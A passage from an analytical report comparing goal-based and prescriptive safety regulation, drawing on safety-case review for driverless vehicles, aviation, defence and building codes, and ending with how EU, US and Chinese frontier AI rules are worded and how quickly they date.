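Defenders can also point out that reviewers could find these faults only because somebody had written the reasoning down. Reviewers can't check the reasoning behind DO-178C's objectives for bad inferences, because the committee left it implicit. Greenwell and colleagues also had no comparison group, and two people separately auditing the same DO-178C file might have missed different things too. The study is good evidence that reviewing arguments is unreliable, but not that it is less reliable than reviewing records.

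Greenwell and colleagues turned their findings into a list of 33 fallacies in eight groups, for engineers with no training in logic. They planned controlled trials to test whether the list would help reviewers detect bad arguments more accurately. A decade later, *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, 2016) still described the review of safety arguments as manual work that needs expensive expertise, and proposed using software for some of it.

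### The objection that regulators lack the skill

To check compliance with a prescriptive standard, a reviewer has to know the methods it names. Critics say that under a goal-based standard, the reviewer has to know every method a developer might choose and how to evaluate an argument. Holloway and Johnson (2014), in *Towards Assessing Necessary Competence*, note that individual regulators often raise this objection. Holloway and Johnson wanted evidence for it, although it sounds obviously true.

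They proposed to begin with a survey of aviation regulators in the United States and the European Union, covering their education, training and daily work. Small experiments would then test three hypotheses:

- Regulators have the knowledge to assess compliance with current standards, which Holloway and Johnson thought almost certain.
- Regulators lack the knowledge to compare the strength of different arguments for the same conclusion.
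- Regulators lack the knowledge to judge a safety argument that does not rely on compliance with current prescriptive standards.

The experiments would be hard to design because each would need an invented system realistic enough to be a fair test but simple enough to have a right answer. Holloway and Johnson also doubted that many regulators would take part, and thought that only the comparison of arguments might work with other people in place of regulators.

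No results from the survey or the experiments appear to have followed. Twelve years later, the belief that goal-based standards demand more of regulators is still based on its plausibility and on reports from people in the field.

NCC Group's consultant reports on the UN's vehicle cybersecurity regulation, which requires manufacturers to run a system for managing security risks. A regulator could just watch a third party try to break into the vehicle, but the consultant thinks it learns more by finding out how the manufacturer chose the test, what it did with the findings, and whether it can show the vehicle before and after a fix. This takes longer and requires someone who understands security engineering. The consultant also says Britain's certification agencies have a significant skills gap in cybersecurity, though NCC Group has an interest in saying so because it sells this kind of expertise.

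Part of the answer is that one person doesn't need all the skills. A reviewer of Holloway and Johnson's paper pointed out that the organisation's competence matters more than any individual's, and Holloway and Johnson agreed. An authority can employ one specialist in machine learning and another in brakes, or hire outside experts for a particular case.

Prescriptive standards also don't remove the need for skill when the technology changes. A regulator who can't tell whether a trained pedestrian detector is good enough under a goal-based standard can't tell under ISO 26262 either. The regulator can still confirm that the records are complete, but this may hide the problem from everyone involved. When technology changes slowly, though, prescriptive standards reduce the expertise needed, because less specialised inspectors can apply what the standards committee worked out.

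### Who judges the safety case under UL 4600

Under UL 4600, the independent assessor mainly looks for missing items and broken links, work that resembles a DO-178C review. The assessor can be an employee of the developer. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the developer can hire UL's commercial testing company or another outside assessor but does not have to.

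The people who judge whether the evidence is good enough are mainly those who helped build the vehicle, even though an explicit argument is supposed to make this easier for a reviewer to judge. In the vertical-distance case, an audit of completeness and traceability could have passed the claim about training, since the claim had four supporting statements and each could be traced.

One reason for this arrangement is that the development team knows the system best. Outside experts in driverless vehicles are also scarce and often work for competitors, and a company may be more candid about weak points in an internal document. An external assessor may be under just as much pressure if the developer chooses and pays the firm. People drafting rules for audits of AI developers face the same choices.

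The arrangement still makes auditability hard to measure. The assessment report leaves out the contents of the safety case, so a second reviewer cannot check the first reviewer's verdict unless the developer chooses to share it. A passenger or insurer told that a vehicle conforms has to trust the company's own assessment of the safety case's substance.

### Edge Case's review of Aurora

Aurora, which operates driverless trucks in Texas, went beyond the minimum by commissioning a review of its safety case from Edge Case, the consultancy that helped UL develop UL 4600. According to Truck News' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora’s autonomous trucking safety case*, Edge Case spent three months examining the overall structure and a representative sample of the evidence, and comparing Aurora's documentation with US government guidance, UL 4600 and other standards, including ISO 26262.

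Sources conflict slightly on the date of the announcement. Webull's *Is Aurora Innovation's (AUR) New Safety Validation Quietly Redefining Its Autonomous Trucking*, on an investor news feed, dates it to June 2026. Truck News wrote that Aurora's driverless service between Dallas and Houston had started "earlier this year", which would suggest 2025, when the service began. The explicit month is probably more reliable than the passing remark.

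Edge Case concluded that the safety case was "well-structured, substantively aligned with industry best practices, and actively maintained". These are judgements about the document. A well-structured and current safety case makes it more likely that the trucks are safe, but Edge Case did not publish a finding that the evidence proves they are. Aurora's chief safety officer went beyond the published verdict by saying the audit had confirmed that the company's technology has an exceptionally strong foundation.

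Aurora's *Safety case framework development and tailoring* gives some idea of what the reviewers could sample. In it, the lowest claims rest on two kinds of evidence. Product evidence includes specifications, test plans and test results. Process evidence, such as an internal audit report, shows that employees produced the product evidence with enough rigour and independence. A reviewer can therefore check both a test result and how the company came to trust it.

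A sample is more likely to reveal widespread faults than an isolated one. Suppose a safety case has 1,000 pieces of evidence and a reviewer reads 60 at random. If 50 of the 1,000 are unsound, the reviewer has about a 95% chance of reading at least one of them. If only one crucial piece is unsound, the chance of reading it is 6%. A representative sample is therefore a good test of how carefully a company works in general, but a poor way to find a single bad result on which the argument depends. To find that result, the reviewer would have to identify the most important evidence and read all of it. The published accounts don't give the size of Edge Case's sample.

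The reviewer's independence is also open to question, because Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board. Aurora disclosed this and said he had no part in selecting the project or in reviewing or influencing the findings. That may be accurate, but an outsider can't verify it, and Edge Case's employees would know that a member of their board runs the company under review.

Edge Case also has a commercial interest in a particular style of safety case. Torc (2025), another driverless truck developer, announced a collaboration in which Edge Case independently assesses its safety case. One stated aim is to align the safety case with Edge Case's published template. Edge Case helped write the standard and has unusual expertise, but it is unlikely to notice faults in its own approach. The Swedish truck company Einride had its audit done by a reviewer with a different background,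 Research Institutes of Sweden, according to Einride's *Independently assessing the safety case for our autonomous trucks*.

### Making safety cases easier to check

The proposed remedies all bring back some prescription, but they apply it to the argument or the evidence rather than the product. They differ in which part of the safety case they prescribe and how quickly that part is likely to go out of date.

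One remedy is the argument pattern, a reusable outline for a common type of claim. A reviewer who has seen the outline before can concentrate on what is different about the new product. In *Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues (2011) tried a set of patterns in two real-world case studies and judged them partly by how well they revealed gaps in the assurance, which matters most to a reviewer. But companies have reported very little reuse of patterns, especially between organisations. Habli and colleagues attribute this mainly to how few people publish their experience. NCC Group's consultant suggests that regulators could publish partial arguments for developers to build on, which would at least make the patterns public.

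Patterns can go out of date, as process rules can. A pattern that divides pedestrian safety into detecting people, steering around them and stopping doesn't suit an end-to-end driving model, but a reviewer used to the pattern might mark the developer down for departing from it.

A standard can instead limit the kinds of argument a developer may use, as the UK's SW01 does for air traffic software. Some of these limits need not mention any technology. Rushby describes a set of standard argument steps from Adelard, each with conditions that must hold before anyone can rely on it. For example, a developer might argue that a system is safe because each of its parts is. That step is valid only if the parts don't affect each other in dangerous ways, so the developer would have to address interactions explicitly. Checking this condition would have exposed the missing handovers in the whole-airspace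 study, and the condition applies equally to hand-written code and trained networks.

This approach makes individual steps easier to check, but a developer still has to show that the interactions are harmless, and reviewers may disagree about whether it has. Rushby also complains that the common notations for safety arguments leave some of their meaning undefined, so two readers can interpret the same diagram differently. Clearer definitions would help with that kind of disagreement, and they would not need to change when the driving software does.

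The remaining option is to write standards for the quality of evidence. Aurora's *Guiding the industry* describes a best practice on evidence from the Autonomous Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, to which Aurora contributed. The consortium designed it to work with any argument structure, so a developer can follow it without adopting someone else's template.

Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* (5 November 2026) reports on a more specialised example, ISO/PAS 34506, a scheme for qualifying the virtual environments in which developers test automated vehicles. It covers how well the simulator performs, how its makers developed it and how vehicle developers use it. These are separate matters, because a simulator that reproduces dry roads accurately can still mislead a company that uses it to test braking on ice. Manufacturers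 and approval authorities can use the scheme for evidence submitted under UN Regulation No. 185, but it does not replace that regulation's requirements.

A standard for qualifying simulators would be most useful for end-to-end models, where UL 4600 is hardest to apply. Their developers can't simply replay old recordings through a new version, so they depend heavily on simulation. Without a common method, each reviewer would have to decide whether to trust each company's simulator. A standard would at least let reviewers ask the same questions, although a qualified simulator doesn't show that the company tested the right situations in it.

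The new specification can also go out of date. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, which develops end-to-end driving models and contributed to the document, welcomed it and looked forward to further work "to cover the latest advances in simulation methods". If simulation methods are already advancing beyond what the specification covers, ISO will have to revise it often. If a new method invalidated it once every two years on average and each revision took three years, it would be out of date 78% of the time, by the formula used earlier for process rules.

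If ISO's method for judging simulators became outdated, it would do less damage than an equally outdated process standard. A developer could still submit results from a newer kind of simulator under the same UN regulation, and the claim about the vehicle would not change. The reviewer would have to judge the simulator without an agreed method, as every reviewer did before ISO published one.

Evidence standards can also make the wrong things easy to check. California requires companies that test automated vehicles to report how often a person takes over from the software. NCC Group's consultant, following Koopman, calls these figures almost meaningless as a measure of safety, because they depend on how aggressively a company tests and which takeovers it counts. Two auditors could each confirm every number in such a report without learning how the vehicle behaves when nobody is there to take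 over.

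## Fixed goals with replaceable methods in aviation, defence and building

A regulator can combine the two kinds of requirement by putting goals in a binding text that rarely changes and keeping a separate list of accepted methods for meeting them. Each listed method is called a means of compliance, and it is not the only way to meet a goal. When engineering practice changes, the regulator can revise the list without changing the goals.

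At the cliff, for example, the law would require the owner to prevent falls, and the regulator's list would accept a one-metre rail. An owner who installs the rail doesn't have to prove that it works, but one who prefers to enclose the viewpoint in glass must show that the glass works. Without any change to the law, the regulator can then add glass to the list, and can remove the rail for paths that allow bicycles if cyclists start falling over it.

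The goals are meant to make the system last, and the list of methods is meant to make most cases easy to check. Both depend on someone noticing when a method is no longer good enough and having the authority and expertise to replace it.

### Who writes, accepts and withdraws the methods

*Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation* (Decker, 2018), a review for the UK government's business department, found that regulators rarely use pure goals or pure rules. They usually mix the two, for example by adding non-binding guidance to binding goals or exceptions to binding rules. Decker finished the review in September 2015, so it doesn't cover the past decade.

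Workplace safety in Britain is one of the longest-running examples. Parliament and ministers set the duties, many of which apply only "so far as is reasonably practicable". The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), writes Approved Codes of Practice that describe how to meet some of those duties. There were 53 codes in 2011. The HSE can withdraw a code with a minister's consent, without any change to the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974.

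The HSE will write a code only if there is clear evidence of a significant or widespread problem, there is a strong presumption in favour of particular methods, and the alternative is likely to be a more prescriptive regulation. The code must also spell out a duty that already exists. For less pressing matters the HSE publishes ordinary guidance, and some industries write their own guidelines.

Guidance has less legal force than a code. Following it is normally enough to comply with the law, but an employer who ignores it doesn't take on the burden of proof that comes with departing from a code.

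The main reason for a separate list is that binding rules are slow to change. Decker quotes a 1995 account in which the US Environmental Protection Agency took over eighteen months to prepare a rule, six months to receive comments, and sixteen more to analyse them and issue the rule, more than three years in total.

A list of accepted methods can also be slow to change. DO-178C is a means of compliance for aircraft software, and its committee took almost seven years to finish it. *Understanding safety engineering practice* (Osborne, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024) gives another example from aviation, the ARP 4754A recommended practices for aircraft systems. The EU intends harmonised standards to play a similar part under its AI law. In each case an outside committee writes the method and the authority decides whether to recognise it, so the list can change only as fast as the slower of the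 two.

### SW01: goals with limits on the argument

Before SW01, a provider of air traffic services could buy equipment from suppliers in several industries and countries, each working to its own safety standard. The usual argument that the software was safe was that its developers had followed one of these standards. But different standards might not give the same degree of assurance. The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) couldn't simply choose one and ban the rest, partly because international agreements discouraged rules that closed markets.

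Penny and colleagues describe the CAA's solution, which set the same goals for everyone but left the choice of standard open. The overall goal was to reduce the risks from the software to a level that was tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. SW01 divided the assurance the CAA needed into four objectives.

| Objective | What the provider must show |
|---|---|
| Configuration consistency | All the evidence comes from a known version of the software, with known site settings |
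| Requirements validity | The safety requirements state what is necessary and sufficient for safety |
| Requirements satisfaction | The software meets those requirements |
| Requirements traceability | Each requirement can be followed into the design and the code, and the other functions do no harm |

None of the four objectives names a programming language or a development process. Suppose a provider installs a radar display that must show each aircraft's new position within four seconds. To show that the software meets this requirement, the provider could submit timing measurements, which SW01 calls direct evidence. The provider would also need backing evidence that the measurements are trustworthy, such as a check on the clock in the test equipment. If the provider later has the display software rewritten in another language, it needs new measurements, but the requirement and the four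 objectives stay the same.

SW01 also set how much evidence the provider needed, using assurance evidence levels from 1 to 5. More critical functions had higher levels and needed deeper and more rigorous arguments. At the higher levels the CAA expected a second, independent argument, because one source of evidence may not be enough. Testing, for example, can't convincingly support a claim of much more than about 100,000 hours between failures. By the same arithmetic as for the shuttles, showing 100,000 hours with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 hours without a failure, or 125 days on a hundred test machines.

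The CAA's SW01 limited the arguments and evidence that a provider could offer for each objective, partly to stop providers from preparing arguments that had no chance of success. Compliance with a process standard could still be part of the evidence, so a provider could switch to a newer standard without waiting for the CAA to amend SW01, as long as its argument stayed within those limits.

Choosing the level proved harder. The CAA wanted it to reflect the project's circumstances as well as how critical the function was. A complex system built by inexperienced contractors at the end of a long supply chain should get more scrutiny than a small one built by an experienced firm. The drafters tried scoring methods and decision graphs but found no procedure they could put in a regulation. They left the provider to propose a level and the regulator to accept it, so two regulators could accept different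 levels for the same software.

Penny and colleagues described SW01 while it was still a draft, so their paper is good evidence of how it was meant to work but contains no results from its use. The difficulties they report among contractors came from two UK defence standards. They expected organisations to need several years to adjust. They suggested that industry clubs share accepted arguments for newcomers to learn from, though they recognised that most safety cases were commercially confidential.

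### Defence Standards 00-55 and 00-56

The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) issued Defence Standards 00-55, on the purchase of safety-critical software, and 00-56, on hazard analysis, as interim documents in 1991. *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56* (Tierney, 1991) reports that 00-55 in particular became an important forum in Britain for the debate about formal methods. Penny and colleagues class parts of both standards as goal-based.

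In January 2005 the MOD released a third issue of 00-56 that moved away from mandating specific processes and required suppliers to justify their systems with safety cases. The MOD declared 00-55 obsolete that April, which left contractors with 00-56 but no separate standard for software.

People had expected 00-56 to explain how to develop and buy safety-related software, but *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (2014) reports that this guidance proved elusive despite several attempts. One attempt to fill the gap was a Standard of Best Practice, which Menon, Hawkins and colleagues introduced in *An Overview of the SoBP for Software* as guidance on complying with the fourth issue of 00-56. Contractors would most want guidance on whether their evidence is sufficient, which *Defence Standard 00-56 Issue 4*, a conference paper on the same issue, calls one of the most subtle questions in building a safety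 argument.

Although officially obsolete, 00-55 remained one of the most frequently downloaded defence standards. In June 2014 Parsons announced a workshop on its return in *Interim Def Stan 00-55 Issue 3* (Parsons, 2014) and wrote that the MOD was "resurrecting" the standard because military software continued to cause problems. GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards, dates the new issue to December 2014, more than nine and a half years after the MOD withdrew the old one. The military aviation regulator wrote that the new 00-55, together with 00-56, now provided "a clear requirement" for assuring programmable equipment (MAA, 2015).

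The MOD still kept the goals. Its guidance describes Issue 6 of 00-56 as retaining the goal-based approach, and lists the new 00-55 beside it. The new 00-55 doesn't prescribe a single method either. Osborne and colleagues explain that the 2016 edition has five principles and requires the contractor to choose an existing open standard, with the MOD's agreement. The contractor must also meet a "Military Delta", a set of extra requirements that make up for the chosen standard's shortfalls in military use. The MOD had found that it needed a set of accepted methods, and it borrowed them from other industries.

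Osborne and colleagues find it unclear how complying with the clauses, the chosen standard and the Military Delta meets the five principles. For example, DO-178C leaves the system requirements unchecked. If the Military Delta didn't cover that gap, a contractor that chose DO-178C could satisfy every clause while the system remained dangerous.

The sequence of events is well documented, and *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* gives the MOD's need for "clarity and consistency" when buying software as a reason for the standard's return. This is evidence that goals without accepted methods are hard to use in contracts. None of these accounts compares failures before and after, so they are not evidence that military software became less safe between 2005 and 2014. The download figures show demand for the old standard but don't measure whether it worked.

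The goals also changed more often than the two-layer idea suggests. 00-56 went from Issue 3 in 2005 to Issue 4 in 2007, and had reached Issue 6 by the time the MOD wrote its guidance. The methods document was issued in 2014, 2016 and 2021, the last according to SAI Global's *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems* (2021). The requirement for a justified safety case lasted in 00-56 more than the wording of the clauses did.

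### Part 23: a whole rulebook moved down a layer

Part 23 is the set of US airworthiness rules for small aeroplanes, those with up to 19 passenger seats and a maximum weight of 19,000 pounds. The older version set detailed design requirements that varied with the aeroplane's weight and engine type. It was written with piston and turbine engines in mind, so a company that wanted to use an electric motor needed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to write special conditions for that design.

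Congress ordered a rewrite of Part 23 in 2013, and the new version took effect in August 2017. It states most requirements as results, such as adequate control of the aeroplane in the conditions it will meet. Section 23.2010 requires the manufacturer to use a means of compliance that the FAA has accepted, which may be an industry consensus standard. A manufacturer may also propose its own method. ASTM International, a standards body, set up a committee of manufacturers, regulators and others to write many of the consensus standards. The FAA accepted a first batch in 2018, some only with changes.

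The FAA also let manufacturers keep using most of the old detailed requirements as one means of compliance. Companies with conventional designs could therefore carry on much as before, and a company with an electric motor no longer had to start from rules written for piston engines.

The FAA has to accept a new edition of an ASTM standard before it can be used to show compliance. This protects the safety goals if a committee lowers its standards, but a backlog at the FAA could delay the use of better methods.

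Part 23 shows that a regulator can reorganise an entire technical rulebook in this way, but any effect on accident rates would be hard to see after only nine years. Most small aeroplanes in service were designed under the older rules, and new designs take years to certify.

### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand's building code is the example that critics of goal-based regulation cite most readily. Decker's account of it draws mainly on the work of Peter May. Until 1991 the country had a complex set of prescriptive building codes. Inspectors couldn't enforce all of them, so each chose which provisions to apply, and enforcement varied. A 1986 review found that the codes were expensive to comply with and left builders little room to use cheaper alternatives.

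A new Act replaced the codes with broad objectives, such as protecting people's health and safety, and more specific objectives under them. Builders could get approval from the local authority or a private certifier.

Water began leaking into new buildings around the mid-1990s. It weakened joints, decks and railings, and in the worst cases could lead to partial or total collapse. Decker cites estimates of 42,000 affected homes and a cost of NZ$11.3 billion, or roughly NZ$270,000 per home.

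The failure was in the decisions about which designs met the goals, not in the goals themselves, since the requirement for a durable and healthy building still applied to the leaking homes. May found that private certifiers were a weak link in accountability, that the trades lacked well-established professional norms, and that some local authorities avoided strict enforcement to attract developers. He described the result for alternative designs as a "race to the bottom".

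A government review in 2002 found that the goals were also at fault, because the performance objectives were incomplete and lacked detail. Another review a year later concluded that the freedom to experiment had led builders to adopt cheap, untested solutions. This innovation was harmful because a leak may take years to appear, and by then the builder has been paid.

There is good evidence for the size of the damage, but how much of it the new code caused is much less certain. Demand for condominiums rose sharply in the same years, and buyers wanted Mediterranean-style homes with plaster finishes. The old codes might not have prevented leaks in these buildings either. May thinks the problems would still have arisen under a more prescriptive system, but that officials would probably have noticed them before they became a crisis. Two government reports recognised the limits of the goal-based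 approach but did not recommend a return to highly prescriptive codes.

US fire safety also uses goal-based rules, especially for unusual buildings, and relies on outside experts to certify designs. The evidence is often harder to check than a leak, because engineers have to simulate a fire and guess how people will react. Even so, May judged the accountability problem to be smaller there, because fire-protection engineers are more professional than New Zealand's private certifiers were. That is one researcher's judgement of two countries, but it suggests that the competence and independence of the people who accept the methods matter more than whether the law uses goals.

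### Decker's evidence and the role of worldview

Decker found very little research that systematically compares the two approaches, so much of his review reports theory or the opinions of regulators who had adopted goal-based regulation. They generally thought goals suited fast-moving fields, such as financial services, and fields with too many different risks for a rulebook to cover, such as workplace safety. The HSE told him that it had seen firms find new ways to comply, which helped its idea of good practice keep up with technology. The HSE was well placed to notice this, but it also had an interest in reporting it.

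Critics complain mainly about accountability. Under a prescriptive rule, the regulator is responsible for whether the rule achieves its purpose. Under a goal-based standard, firms and their advisers decide what the goal means in practice, and nobody may be legally responsible for bad advice. New Zealand's certifiers are the obvious example.

Small firms often lack the staff to work out what a goal requires, so some do too little and others pay consultants for work the law does not require. A 2011 review of British workplace safety law, which Decker cites, reported estimates that small firms spent almost six times as much per employee on risk assessments as large ones. It also recorded complaints that consultants sold small firms advice with little or no benefit to safety. The review judged the regulations broadly fit for purpose. Some small firms had asked for more prescriptive rules, which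 they would have found cheaper to follow.

Decker's clearest natural experiment is Montana's decision in 1995 to replace its numerical daytime speed limit with a duty to drive in a "reasonable and prudent" way. The state restored a numerical limit three years later. Researchers found little short-term change in how fast or how safely residents drove. But fast and somewhat reckless driving by tourists increased significantly, drivers and police disagreed about what the phrase meant, and contested cases accumulated in the courts. Some evidence suggested that drivers were getting used to the rule.

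Montana's rule set a goal but listed no accepted speeds. A two-layer version might have added that 70 miles an hour in dry daylight would normally count as prudent. Police and visitors would then have had a common reference point, and drivers would still have had to slow down on wet roads.

Because evidence of this kind is rare, safety engineers have asked whether the preference for goals or prescription has an empirical basis or rests on assumptions about how developers and regulators behave. They haven't settled the question. Whether goals bring benefits or pitfalls depends on whether the assumptions behind them hold.

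People tend to prefer goal-based standards if they trust developers to know their own product, to want it to be safe and to be honest about its weaknesses. They tend to prefer prescriptive standards if they think a committee's accumulated experience is better than the average developer's judgement. Researchers could test parts of both views, for example by measuring how often developers find hazards that the standard doesn't mention or miss hazards that it does. In New Zealand, the assumption that certifiers would act as independent professionals turned out to be false.

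Safety professionals in one recent study leaned towards goals. In *Guided by principles or rules*, Pilbeam, Denyer and Sutliff asked 29 professionals to help write 18 safety practices, each as both a rule and a principle, and to rate them. The participants considered both forms essential. They thought the principles were harder to put into practice but ultimately more effective, especially in complex situations. The study measured beliefs, not accidents, so it can't show whether those beliefs are right.

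### When an accepted method becomes the rule

A list of accepted methods is formally optional, but firms may treat it as compulsory. Following the list takes little work and is certain to be accepted, whereas any other method requires an argument that the regulator might reject. Even a firm with a better method may decide that proposing it isn't worth the risk.

Decker found that some solicitors in England and Wales read non-binding examples as rules. In 2011 their regulator had replaced many detailed rules with ten principles, a set of required outcomes, and examples of behaviour that might show a firm had achieved them. The regulator partly blamed legal training, which emphasises following rules, for how solicitors read the examples. Its handbook was still more than 400 pages long in 2014.

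Regulators can cause the same problem by publishing too much. The UK's former financial regulator explained its principles through speeches, policy documents and other statements. Firms then searched each speech for signs of a change in approach, and had less certainty than a single rulebook would have given them.

Relying on the listed method is sometimes harmless. If every cliff owner installs the same rail because it is on the list, inspection is easy and most visitors are safe. The regulator can still replace the rail faster than it could amend a law. But if nobody tries anything else, the regulator has no evidence about alternatives when it needs to revise the list.

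Firms can also exploit a choice between rules and principles. The financial regulator once let firms either follow detailed rules or show that their own approach met the principles. One worry was that a firm could look for a loophole in the rules and, if challenged, argue that it had been following the principles all along. Requiring firms to choose and explain their route before acting would prevent most of this, but it would also slow firms with good reasons to change course.

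### When the list falls behind

Australia's defence aviation regulator, DASA, warns that design standards may not keep up with technology, because reviewing and updating them often takes many years, and that they may not suit novel applications, which can bring new hazards. It therefore requires developers to search for hazards in the whole system as well as follow the standards. This helps with gaps in the standards, because developers have to look for hazards that the standards' writers never considered.

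An outdated list does the most harm when it still includes a bad old method, because a developer can use that method without having to justify it. By the formula used earlier for process rules, a list that needs one change a year and takes five years to revise is out of date 99% of the time, however long the goals above it last.

Adding a method to an approved list is usually easier than removing one. A manufacturer that invents a method has a reason to ask for its approval and supply the evidence. Nobody has the same reason to ask for a method's withdrawal, and the firms that rely on it will probably object. A regulator that wants an up-to-date list may therefore need to set an expiry date for each entry, so that supporters have to justify keeping it.

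Even if a regulator changes its list of methods promptly, the change takes time to reach engineers. Osborne and colleagues point out that companies write internal procedures intended to satisfy a published standard, and follow those instead of the standard itself. The procedures are usually private, and the purpose of a requirement can get lost when companies write them. If a regulator replaces a method, each company has to rewrite its procedures and retrain its staff, and outsiders may not be able to see whether it has.

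The listed methods may also never have had strong evidence behind them. Osborne and colleagues note that the techniques in IEC 61508, a general standard for the safety of electronic systems that ISO 26262 adapts for cars, are based on committee members' judgement and experience rather than an evaluation of data.

### When the people under the rules write the methods

The companies that use the newest methods usually know them best, so regulators often rely on those companies to write the list of accepted methods, or at least to propose entries for it. The regimes differ in who makes the final decision on what the list includes.

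| Regime | Who sets the goals | Who writes the methods | Who accepts them |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK workplace safety | Parliament and ministers | HSE, with further guidelines from industry | HSE, or a court after a prosecution |
| SW01 | CAA | The provider, using any suitable standard | CAA, by approval or audit |
| Defence Standard 00-55 since 2014 | MOD | Standards committees, with additions by the MOD | MOD, for each contract |
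| Part 23 | FAA | ASTM committees or the manufacturer | FAA |
| New Zealand building in the 1990s | Parliament | For alternative designs, the industry | A local authority or private certifier |

Decker describes this reliance as a possible route to a subtle form of regulatory capture that requires no bribes or threats. The regulator comes to depend on the industry's account of what the goal means, and each reasonable-sounding interpretation makes the goal a little easier to meet.

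Outside engineering, US bank mortgage lending between 1982 and 2009 was limited mainly by the principles that it should be "safe and sound" and use "prudent" standards. Regulators added non-binding guidance but largely left bank managers to decide which practices were unsafe. Critics argue that this allowed banks to sell risky and unfamiliar loans that raised short-term profits, and that homeowners suffered large losses when the market collapsed. Congress responded in 2010 with more prescriptive rules, including minimum standards for checking borrowers and a ban on loans with little or no documentation.

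The fact that industry wrote the methods doesn't by itself explain these failures, because manufacturers also help to write the ASTM standards for small aeroplanes, and contractors choose their own software standard under 00-55. But in both of those cases, officials examine the method before anyone can rely on it. The FAA can accept a standard with changes, and the MOD can add a requirement that the original committee left out. In New Zealand, by contrast, a builder could take an unusual design to a private certifier, or to a local authority that wanted more building in its area.

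The value of official acceptance depends on the officials' ability to find the weak point in a method that others understand better. The MOD could write its Military Delta because it knew from experience how military use differs from civil use. A regulator without that experience could approve the industry's proposal unchanged and still appear to have checked it.

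## How frontier AI rules are worded and how fast the wording ages

Regulators of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, depend on a few companies for much of what they know about it. Those companies change how they build their models almost every year. Governments in Europe, the United States and China have written rules and standards for frontier AI anyway, and some of the wording is already out of date.

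### The EU's duties and the Code beneath them

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. These duties are listed in *Article 55*, which the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, reproduces on its website. The cybersecurity duty is goal-based because it requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" without naming any kind of encryption or access control. The evaluation duty is mixed. Providers must test their models, including with adversarial tests in which people try to make the model do something harmful, but the required "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" can change. The duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay" prescribes an action and is vague only about timing.

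The Act has the same two layers as the aviation and building rules. A provider can rely on an approved code of practice until a harmonised standard (a European standard requested by the Commission) is published. After that, a provider that follows the standard is legally presumed to comply. A provider that uses neither must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

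The European standards bodies are still writing the harmonised standards, mostly for high-risk uses such as software that screens job applicants. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards weren't ready. So a law whose goals don't depend on any technique may still have to wait for the methods of meeting them. The version of the amendment on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, also changes the definition of a "safety component", which EU legislators had found unclear and at risk of classifying too many systems as high-risk. The original definition was about two years old, and the stated reason for changing it was this lack of clarity, not a change in technology.

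The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the detail for general-purpose models. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. But the chapter sets few numerical targets. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no key performance indicators, and its drafters said not to expect any in the final version. They sharpened the reporting commitments instead.

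The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* lists the chapter's ten commitments. Companies that sign must keep the systemic risks from their models "acceptable", by criteria that each company specifies for itself. UL 4600 similarly lets the developer define acceptable risk in its safety case.

The Code is more exact about documents and dates. A company must write a Safety and Security Framework describing how it assesses and reduces systemic risks. It must reassess the framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. Each update needs a changelog of what changed and why, and the company must send an unredacted copy within five business days to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. The company must also estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest risk level any of them has reached so far.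 *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) lists incident deadlines of two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches.

### American and Chinese texts

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act has a similar requirement. Zhang and colleagues describe both laws, and also a Chinese national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which instead gives concrete criteria for the tests a service must pass before release. The standard covers 31 categories of risk, mostly about content, fairness and individual rights.

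| Text | Status in October 2026 | What it leaves open | What it prescribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | In force | What counts as adequate security, and which evaluation tools to use | Adversarial testing and incident reports |
| EU Code, safety chapter | Voluntary | The level of acceptable risk and the choice of safeguards | Yearly reassessment, changelogs and reporting deadlines |
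| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The content of the company's framework | Publishing and following it; reporting imminent danger to life within 24 hours |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 | The safeguards in the company's framework | A detailed description of them; reporting safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits begin in 2028 | | Yearly audits |
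| China GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended standard | | Specific tests and numerical thresholds |

Most of the prescriptive wording in the European and American texts concerns documents, dates and reports, so it should age slowly. A two-day deadline means the same thing for a language model, a robot controller or a kind of model nobody has built yet, much as the Victorian rule requiring two outlets for every coal seam didn't depend on the type of pump. An auditor can easily check whether a developer met a deadline, but learns little from that about whether the model is safe.

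Other clauses stay current without amendment because they refer to something that changes. Under the Code, a model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, presumably because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. As free models improve, the exemption covers more models. It would also cover a dangerous model if somebody had already released a more capable one, although by then better security for the weaker model wouldn't help much.

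Signatories to the Code recognise that they will often have to adopt at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. This wording stays current as the field advances, but someone has to decide what the state of the art is, and the companies under the rule do much of the research that defines it. The Code also provides for "purposive interpretation", which means reading each clause in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. This helps when a clause fits a new kind of model badly, but it also gives honest readers more room to disagree.

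### The training-compute threshold

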